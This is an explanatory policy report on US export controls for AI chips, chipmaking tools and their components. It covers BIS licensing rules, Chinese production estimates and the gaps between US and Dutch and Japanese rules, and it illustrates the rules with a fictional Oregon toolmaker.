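# Extending Semiconductor Export Controls to Components, Packaging Materials and Foreign Products Made with US Technology

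## How AI chips are made and how US export controls work

The United States restricts exports of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and a group of countries under US arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify the civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology that need an export licence. The present controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) cited two reasons for them: China's military modernisation and its policy of military-civil fusion, which makes it harder to tell commercial buyers from military ones.

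China can either buy advanced AI chips or make them. To make them, it needs tools, parts for those tools, memory and packaging materials, much of which comes from abroad. Several proposals would therefore extend US controls to the components of chipmaking tools, chip packaging materials, and more of the goods that foreign companies make with US technology. One of these, the MATCH Act, a bill on tools and components, was on its way into the annual US defence bill in early December 2026. Whether such an extension would work, and what downsides it would have, depends on which suppliers in the production chain are hard to replace and on what the rules already cover.

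### From design to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many of the multiplications behind AI models at once. One example is the Nvidia H200, which the US government has allowed some Chinese companies to buy. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H200 but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use design software, whose main suppliers are the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. Nvidia's main American rival is AMD, and in China, Huawei designs the Ascend series. The designer sends the design as a set of data files to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies.

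Nvidia's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. The two largest wafer suppliers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that also comes mostly from Japan. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. An etching tool cuts the pattern into the film, an ion implanter changes how parts of the silicon conduct, and measuring tools check the result. This cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Most of the machines come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States; Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai of Japan; and ASML and ASM International of the Netherlands. Official texts call the machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. Their makers assemble them from purchased components such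 as lasers, power generators and wafer holders.

Lithography largely determines how small a chip's circuits can be. Only ASML makes machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. The best lithography machines China can buy are DUV immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through water. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses them to print finer patterns by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. In *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called this method critical to SMIC's 7-nanometre (nm) chips, including AI chips for Huawei. A figure such as 7 nm names a manufacturing generation, not a measured dimension. US rules class logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, and memory chips past set density thresholds,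 as advanced-node chips.

A processor this fast sits idle unless data arrives fast enough, so the H200 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, join the chips in each stack. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. In late 2024 Huawei was buying its HBM from these companies, most notably Samsung. CSIS quotes an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

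The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one device. TSMC's method, Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS), sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts the slab on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. Japanese and Taiwanese companies are the leading suppliers of these substrates. Specialist packaging companies, known in US rules as outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), do related work; they include ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. After testing, the finished accelerator goes to a server maker.

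Some of these steps depend on very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, against 1,410 for cloud computing. The packaging score is the square of 90, so it rests on one estimate, that a single firm does close to 90 per cent of the packaging for current accelerators. If that share were 80 per cent, the score would still be at least 6,400 and the ranking would not change.

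### How the licensing rules work

Goods are subject to the EAR when US export law covers them, wherever in the world they are. These include anything that leaves the United States, anything of US origin already abroad, and some goods made by foreign companies. Foreign-made goods can be covered under the foreign direct product rule, based on the US technology used to make them, or under the de minimis rule, based on their share of controlled US content. Most goods subject to the EAR don't need a licence. Whether one is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

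BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items and gives each entry a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, the B stands for production and test equipment, and the last three digits identify the entry. The second character is D for software and E for technology, meaning know-how. Advanced chipmaking tools fall under 3B001 and 3B002, AI chips under 3A090, and computers that contain such chips under 4A090. An ordinary item with no entry is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

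When an export requires a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with other departments. Under a policy of case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve, and many companies do not bother to apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives a rough measure of this effect. It moved one class of AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and BIS forecast 100 more applications a year as a result.

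A countrywide control requires a licence to send an item to anyone in a given country. An end-use control applies when the item will be used for a stated purpose, such as making advanced chips. The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS combines all three. According to CSIS, countrywide controls cover tools that are useful only for advanced chips, while end-use and Entity List controls cover a much larger group of "node-agnostic" tools, which are used for both old and new generations of chip. This lets toolmakers keep selling to Chinese factories that make older kinds of chip, but it also makes the rules for most tools depend on accurate information about the buyer.

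### One shipment under each control

Alder Tools, a fictional company in Oregon, sells a deposition machine to Lin River Microelectronics, a fictional chipmaker in Wuxi. The machine ships from Portland, so it is subject to the EAR.

Alder's engineers first compare the machine with the Commerce Control List. If it can deposit one of the metal films that 3B001 describes, Alder needs a licence, whatever assurances Lin River gives. If the machine falls just short of the parameters, the countrywide control does not apply, even though a skilled customer might be able to use it for advanced production. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had trouble drawing this line. Its first rule covered some equipment for depositing tungsten, and a commenter objected that factories had used such equipment for more than two decades, on chips of 90 nm and larger. BIS rewrote the entry more specifically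 in 2023.

The end-use control could still apply to the sale. It covers almost any item subject to the EAR, including replacement seals, if Alder knows the factory makes advanced-node chips. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so Alder cannot ignore warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. But suppose Lin River's manager signs a statement that the line makes 28 nm chips, and nothing Alder sees contradicts it. Alder ships without a licence, and a year later Lin River starts making 7 nm chips on the line. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, whom CSIS quotes, argue that this is the ordinary case, since most tools for 7 nm production can plausibly be used for 28 nm too. In response to a similar worry about the resale of tools inside China, BIS has said that toolmakers usually keep staff on site. But this safeguard relies on a seller's employees to report their own customer, which weakens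 it.

If Lin River is on the Entity List, Alder needs a licence for the items that the listing covers, often everything subject to the EAR, despite Lin River's statement about 28 nm chips. Because the list identifies companies by name, Lin River can evade the control by having an unlisted company place the order. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had obtained US equipment and components through a network of shell companies and partner firms. BIS issued a rule in 2025 to extend the listings to certain affiliates of listed companies, but then suspended it until 9 November 2026, with the option of a further extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). During the suspension, a parent's listing does not by itself require Alder to seek a licence for a sale to an unlisted subsidiary.

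### Controls on finished chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls finished chips using performance thresholds, based mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The first rule, in 2022, applied only to chips that also had a fast connection to other chips, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with a slower connection. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance relative to their area.

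Nvidia then built the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,370 but fast memory. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports now needed a licence. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) covers that round of tightening. The policy had changed again by August, when Nvidia told investors that it had received some H20 licences and that officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more of the revenue.

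President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but the agency now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that no US customer will wait longer as a result and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US sales of the product. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Chinese-owned buyers outside China still face a presumption of denial.

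The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit, so this was a large concession on paper, but its practical effect has been small so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

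A restricted customer might also get chips directly from a foundry by ordering through a designer that hides the connection. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, addresses this route by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome the presumption. In November 2026, BIS removed two ways of doing so for designers from China and a number of other countries.

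Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent computing power that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. For comparison, CSIS wrote in 2024 that a leading AI data centre might hold as many as 100,000 Nvidia processors.

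Operators cannot split the work among sites to stay under the limit, because linked data centres count together, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The duty can also arise after delivery, when an operator starts renting out chips it already has. Operators serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the parties notify BIS. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

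The legal basis for the remote-access control is open to doubt. BIS had earlier advised that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. The doubt applies mainly to the rental of chips already abroad, since BIS has long regulated shipments of the chips themselves.

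The table sets these measures beside the tool rules of the same years.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip and tool rule | Required licences for advanced AI chips and for tools essential to advanced-node chips; added end-use controls and limits on support by US persons |
| October 2023 | Revised chip rule | Introduced TPP and ended sales of the slower-connection versions |
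| October 2023 | Revised tool rule | Added tool types under 3B001 and 3B002; extended the licence requirement to all arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
| December 2024 | Tool and memory rules | Placed HBM more advanced than the HBM2 generation under countrywide control; added tools for HBM and packaging and two foreign direct product rules; put 140 organisations on the Entity List, by CSIS's count |
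| January 2025 | Foundry rule | Made foundries and packagers presume that advanced logic chips are restricted |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Set worldwide chip licensing by country tier; BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Stopped unlicensed H20 sales to China; some licences followed by August |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
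| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Required licences for large-scale computing services to Chinese companies from data centres abroad |

Congress may soon add to these controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, one generation above the H200. Eastland, who reported on the bills for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026, says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it would be permanent. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Neither bill was law when Eastland wrote. Congressional leaders had cleared both, along with the MATCH Act, for the final defence bill, but had not yet published that bill or brought it to a vote.

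## Why controls on finished chips leave gaps upstream

The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act both deal with finished chips. The case for the MATCH Act, and for upstream controls in general, is that a chip control loses its effect once the buyer can make the chip. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, put this case to a House subcommittee in November 2025. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, argues in outline as follows:

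1. Refusing to sell China advanced AI chips holds it back only as far as it cannot make them itself.
2. To make them, China needs foreign tools.
3. To make its own tools, China needs foreign components.
4. So a control on chips alone delays China without stopping it, because China can buy the tools and components and build plants that replace the missing chips.

The United States already controls chipmaking tools as well as chips, so the dispute is about the tools and components that still reach China and how much difference they make.

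### How many AI chips China makes

Chinese output is still small, though estimates vary widely. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China in 2025. It also cites press reports that put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, its most powerful chip at the time, and an analysis that put it at 800,000. The committee expected American companies to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. These estimates put Chinese output at between 1.4 and 5.7 per cent of the American number. The gap in computing power was wider still, because many of the American chips were Nvidia Blackwell products with two to four times the performance of a 910C.

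Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each one counts. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, write in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that most of the 800,000 accelerators used silicon that TSMC had made in Taiwan and Huawei had stockpiled. The government figure covers only chips made in China, so it is the better guide to what Chinese plants could produce in 2025.

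Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into accelerators. If each accelerator used two, that would be enough for 800,000 accelerators. The analysis behind the 2025 figure of 800,000 forecast only about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 if HBM remained scarce.

Public evidence on yield, the share of chips that work, is poor. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a March 2025 trade report that SMIC's 5 nm process would cost 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. SMIC had not finished developing the process at the time, and the yield figure does not apply to its older 7 nm process. Even if the figure is right, a company with state backing may accept four failed chips for each good one. Refusing to sell chips therefore still deprives China of a great deal of computing power, but this loss will shrink if Chinese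 plants expand.

### What the lithography machines could produce

Fedasiuk and Torres used ASML's sales to estimate how far the plants could expand. ASML shipped 129 DUV immersion machines of the relevant type in 2024. Chinese buyers took about 70 per cent of its immersion sales, which implies roughly 90 machines. A machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour, running nonstop for a year, makes about 2.4 million exposures (275 × 8,760). A 7 nm wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and multipatterning adds more exposures for about a dozen critical layers. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers.

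At 100 exposures per wafer, 90 machines could process about 2.2 million wafers a year, or more if simpler machines printed the coarser layers. This is a generous upper estimate, because no machine runs without stopping and many of these print ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

Even so, Huawei would need only a small part of this capacity. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 20 per cent of them work, each wafer gives 12 good dies. At that rate, 1.6 million dies take about 133,000 wafers, or 6 per cent of the 2.2 million. This supports AEI's claim that China already has enough lithography machines to meet Huawei's target. It also suggests that something else is limiting output, such as memory, packaging, other tools or engineering skill. If so, a ban on new lithography machines would do little to reduce Huawei's output in the next few years, unless the machines already in China broke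 down for lack of service.

### China's dependence on foreign tools and components

McGuire estimates that a plant using only Chinese tools probably could not make chips finer than 90 nm, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 per cent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020. They are weakest in lithography. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, published after the MATCH Act was introduced in April 2026, still found no confirmed use of a Chinese immersion machine in production.

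The claim that China needs foreign tools is therefore strong for lithography and for plants not yet equipped, but weaker for plants that already have their tools and mainly need servicing and spare parts. The committee overlooks this when it predicts that China's advanced chip production would "grind to a halt" without new sales. McGuire more carefully predicts that China can maintain its existing 7 nm production for the foreseeable future unless foreign companies also stop servicing the tools.

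There is less evidence about components. The committee notes that toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. ASML, for example, depends on one German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, for its lenses and mirrors, and has told investors it could not operate for long without them. Chinese toolmakers probably depend on outside suppliers too, but this does not show how much of a Chinese machine comes from abroad. McGuire adds that the United States and Japan are the largest suppliers of tool subsystems, and that Chinese toolmakers still buy from Japan.

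McGuire says China's best logic production was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and is now three behind. He attributes the wider gap to the tool controls, some of which he helped design. The ban on EUV machines is a plausible cause, since China still cannot make chips more advanced than 7 nm at scale.

### What the toolmakers sold to China

Over 11 months, the House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools. In 2024 the five companies earned $38 billion in China from tools and services, which was 39 per cent of their combined revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. Tokyo Electron relied on China most, for 44 per cent of its revenue, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to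 China* (2025).

The $38 billion total is approximate, because the committee took the companies' figures as accurate and added up financial years that end in different months. A larger problem is that the total covers tools for every kind of chip, so it shows that China relies on these five suppliers but not how much of the equipment they sold went into advanced production.

The committee also counted sales to "restricted companies", meaning companies on any of three US government lists and their known affiliates. Only one of these lists, the Entity List, requires exporters to get a licence. In 2024, the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies already on a list, 56 per cent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two firms' combined sales to them had more than tripled.

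The committee concludes that foreign suppliers gained while American ones held back. Some of this may well be backfill, in which a supplier in one country replaces the sales of a restricted supplier in another. Tokyo Electron's gains fit that explanation because the company competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. Backfill doesn't explain most of ASML's sales, because no American company makes rival lithography machines.

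### Where US and allied rules differ

Dutch and Japanese companies could make these sales because their governments' rules are looser. The table is based on McGuire's November 2025 comparison, with details from the Select Committee. "Advanced plants" are plants that make advanced-node chips.

| What the rules cover | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools sold countrywide | Licence needed for more than three dozen types of tool used only for advanced chips | Similar lists; the Netherlands also restricts ASML's newest DUV immersion models, but most Chinese plants can buy older ones |
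| Tools sold to advanced plants | Licence needed for all tools, including ordinary ones | Licence needed for some additional advanced tools; ordinary tools mostly unrestricted |
| Servicing | US companies and citizens need a licence to service any tool in an advanced plant | Largely unrestricted |
| Components sold to Chinese toolmakers | Licence needed for most Chinese toolmakers, because they are on the Entity List | Unrestricted, except for parts specially designed for tools under countrywide control |

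ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service tools in advanced Chinese plants, although American companies could not.

If the Netherlands and Japan copied the US rules, the differences in servicing, components and sales to advanced plants would disappear. But most Chinese plants could still buy older DUV immersion machines, because the United States does not control those countrywide either. According to the Select Committee's data, after the Dutch government restricted ASML's newest immersion models countrywide in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero. Buyers moved to the next best machine, the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, and orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

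### Subsidiaries that no list names

Because BIS officials assess each subsidiary separately for the Entity List, a chipmaker can build a plant under a new company and buy tools for it until BIS lists that company too. McGuire's examples include new SMIC plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, and Huawei-linked plants across the street from listed ones. SMIC describes its new plants as 28 nm sites. McGuire says they are working on finer chips but cites no evidence.

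The suspended BIS Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, would close part of this gap. It would extend a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold 50 per cent or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds these stakes together, so it would cover a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. It would also cover companies further down a chain of ownership.

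The rule was in force for less than six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths in return, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not changed the rule itself, which will return after that date unless the agency acts again.

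Even if it were in force, the rule would miss some related companies. It depends on ownership, so it would not cover a plant that a company on the list controlled through board seats while holding 49 per cent. It also would not cover sister companies whose common parent is not on the list. One investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controls PXW, SwaySure and PST, three chipmakers linked to Huawei. The United States restricted PXW in December 2022 but left SwaySure and PST off its lists until December 2024. In the meantime, both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

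According to Lam's accounts, its sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all the companies that were under restriction by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The Select Committee infers that Lam may have moved its business to substitute customers that BIS had not yet listed, which would have been legal at the time.

### Older plants that buy tools for newer ones

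A company could also buy an NXT:1980i for a plant that makes 28 nm chips, which is a normal purchase, and then move it to an advanced plant or start making advanced chips at the same site. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters of the MATCH Act want to prevent such transfers by SMIC, Huawei and three other companies.

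It is unclear how often Chinese companies divert these machines. The Select Committee says they "could be diverting" them but documents no case. AEI says companies bought machines legally and then upgraded them. In either case, BIS has cited the presence of the toolmaker's staff as a safeguard, but this offers less protection with a Dutch machine because Dutch rules largely allow ASML to service tools in advanced plants.

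The committee's main remedy is a countrywide control on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced plants use. Companies could hardly design around such a simple test, and Chinese plants could no longer pass new tools to one another, because none of them could buy the tools. But plants that make ordinary chips of about 90 nm and finer also use 300 mm wafers, so the control would block many sales unrelated to AI. The committee accepts this because it also wants to slow China's production of older chips.

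The committee also proposes location tracking and regular inspections by the toolmaker for any tools that remain on sale. Inspections would be needed because tracking could detect that a machine had moved, but not that a plant had switched to making finer chips.

### Lawful sales and evasion

Most of the trade described so far appears to have been legal. The House Select Committee on the CCP says it did not look for violations, and it accuses no toolmaker of any. Some of the sales had explicit US approval. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced tools.

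Where a tool is made also matters, because American toolmakers have factories in Malaysia and Singapore. Suppose Alder Tools, the fictional Oregon company, builds its deposition machine in Malaysia. Until December 2024, overseas subsidiaries could sell certain tools without a licence to some plants on the Entity List, even when the parent company could not ship to those plants from the United States. McGuire says companies were doing this. BIS then extended its rules to tools made in most countries, exempting 33 allies. Malaysia and Singapore are not among them, so Alder would now generally need a licence to supply a listed advanced plant from either country.

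If the machine is not under countrywide control, Alder could still ship it from either Malaysia or Oregon to an unlisted plant that makes 28 nm chips. The rules also cover fewer types of foreign-made tools than American-made ones. A rise in China's tool imports from Southeast Asia is therefore not by itself a sign of smuggling.

McGuire thinks the December 2024 change worked, because American toolmakers sold less to restricted plants in the following three months. But sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted companies also appear to have fallen in the committee's early figures for 2025, even though the change exempted Dutch and Japanese goods. Some of the American decline may therefore have had another cause.

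Evasion means breaking the rules, for example by ordering through a shell company for a listed buyer or passing a controlled tool to a listed plant without a licence. More inspectors and heavier penalties could reduce evasion, but governments would have to change the rules to stop legal sales, such as an ASML sale that Dutch law allows or a Lam sale to a company that BIS has not yet listed.

### Whether chip sales, smuggling and rented computing are larger gaps

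One objection to upstream controls is that China has easier ways to get computing power than making chips. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than four times the US government's upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend chips in China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad.

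Others may have obtained smuggled chips. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and the case became a criminal investigation in 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that the department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026.

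Supporters of upstream controls can reply that the government can close these routes much faster than it can undo a tool sale. The approved chips had not shipped by May 2026, and BIS restricted large-scale rentals with a single rule. But a lithography machine can keep making chips for many years after delivery. Tighter limits on chip sales and rentals would also make China rely more on its own production, which would make controls on tools more valuable.

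The objection is right about 2026, because the approved chips, had they shipped, would probably have given China more computing power than its own plants did. This means tool controls could not hold China back while large chip sales went ahead, though they still have some use.

The same department enforces both kinds of control, which is a harder problem for supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, according to The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back to avoid a rift with China. The government suspended the Affiliates Rule to protect relations with China, and it could also suspend a new rule on tools. This is one reason Congress is considering writing tool controls into law.

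## Controls on the components of chipmaking tools

A ban on chipmaking tools loses much of its effect if Chinese companies can buy the parts and build the tools themselves. In Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, Alex Rubin, a former China analyst at the CIA, compares this with China's C919 airliner. A Chinese company assembles the C919 partly from American and European parts and competes with Boeing and Airbus.

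The United States already restricts many tool components, but two large gaps remain. Some parts fall outside the countrywide control because they also fit unrestricted tools, and European and Japanese suppliers can sell China most of what they make.

### Tools, components and ordinary parts

Under the EAR, an end item is a machine or system ready for its intended use, and a component is an item that is useful only with an end item. A part is a single piece that normally cannot be taken apart without damage. An etching tool is an end item, the power generator inside it is a component, and a ceramic ring in its chamber is a part. In policy debates, people usually call all of a tool's pieces components or subcomponents.

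Large chipmaking tools are shipped in pieces, which blurs the line between a component and a finished machine. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Applied Materials makes ion implanting equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and typically ships it directly to the customer's plant. The complete machine is first assembled there, with other components that come from Asia through Singapore.

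Applied Materials assembled tools in South Korea, reportedly largely from American parts, and sent them to restricted Chinese customers. In February 2026 it settled the resulting case for $252 million. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* notes that this was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, so the transactions were worth about $126 million. Customs officials decide where a product comes from by asking whether work done in a country has turned the materials into something new. BIS refused to apply that test but set no clear standard of its own, so companies still can't be sure when assembly abroad turns American parts into a foreign tool.

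A spare part may be physically identical to a component of a new tool, but different US rules apply depending on who receives it. A Chinese toolmaker would use a laser to build another machine, while a chip plant would use the same laser to keep an old machine running. Makers of general industrial parts, such as pumps, valves and cables, sell to many industries and may not know that any of their customers build chipmaking tools.

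### What "specially designed" means

In the heading of entry 3B001, which Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A* reproduces, BIS covers a list of chipmaking machines and their "specially designed" components and accessories. The EAR define this term in two steps. An item first falls within it by meeting either of two conditions:

1. Its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for the performance or functions that the entry describes.
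2. It is a part, component or accessory for use in or with a listed item.

The second condition alone would restrict every bolt in a listed machine. The definition therefore releases an item if any one of several exclusions applies. The main ones are these:

- The item is a simple piece such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- It has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as a part of some other product that is already in production. That other product must be off the control list or subject only to the light controls that the United States applies for anti-terrorism reasons.
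- Records from the time show that the developer meant it for both restricted and unrestricted products, or for general use.
- BIS has formally ruled that it is not specially designed.

Suppose that Alder Tools, the fictional Oregon company, makes one deposition machine that 3B001 describes and an older one that is not listed. A heater that fits only the listed machine is specially designed for it, so Alder needs a licence to send one to any buyer in China. Both machines use the same power generator, which is at least as hard to make as the heater. But the generator falls under the exclusion for shared parts, so the countrywide control does not apply to it.

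This matters a great deal for chipmaking tools because toolmakers reuse good subsystems from one machine to the next. The test depends on what else a part fits and why it was developed, not on whether a Chinese toolmaker could find a replacement, even though the availability of replacements matters most for slowing China's tool industry. The test can therefore release an excellent generator from control while restricting a plain metal bracket.

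The test also gives suppliers a lawful way to keep their products outside the control. A company that develops one generator for the whole market, and keeps the documents to prove it, has a better claim to an exclusion than one that builds a special version for advanced machines.

### What US rules cover now

BIS restricts tool components in three ways. The first is a countrywide control on listed tools and on what McGuire calls sophisticated components specially designed for them. Because this control applies regardless of the buyer, it is the hardest of the three to evade with a shell company, but it covers only parts that meet the "specially designed" test.

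An end-use control covers items that will help someone develop or make chipmaking tools in China. Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) describes the original rule of October 2022 as applying to the development or production of any parts, components or equipment under a long list of tool entries. The rule therefore also covered items for a Chinese company that made only components. A year later BIS narrowed it to items that have their own entry on the Commerce Control List, so it no longer covers EAR99 parts, which have no entry.

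The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added many Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS chose some of them to impair their ability to make tools and related items. These listings matter for components because they often cover EAR99 parts as well.

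The countrywide control does not cover the shared power generator, and the end-use control covers it only if the generator has an entry on the Commerce Control List and the seller knows that the buyer makes tools. If the buyer is on the Entity List, the seller needs a licence whether or not those conditions are met. A new toolmaker that BIS has not yet listed could therefore buy the generator without a licence if the generator is an EAR99 item, meaning that it has no entry on the Commerce Control List.

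### Parts from Europe and Japan

On 20 November 2025, a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents. The witnesses were McGuire, the trade lawyer Kevin Wolf, and Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Export Control Loopholes*, 2025). Ball (2025) testified that specialised components often escape control and that Chinese companies use them to rebuild advanced tools for themselves. He also said that American and allied companies may sell China some components even of EUV machines. Ball did not name these components, so his testimony doesn't show how much they would help China build such a machine.

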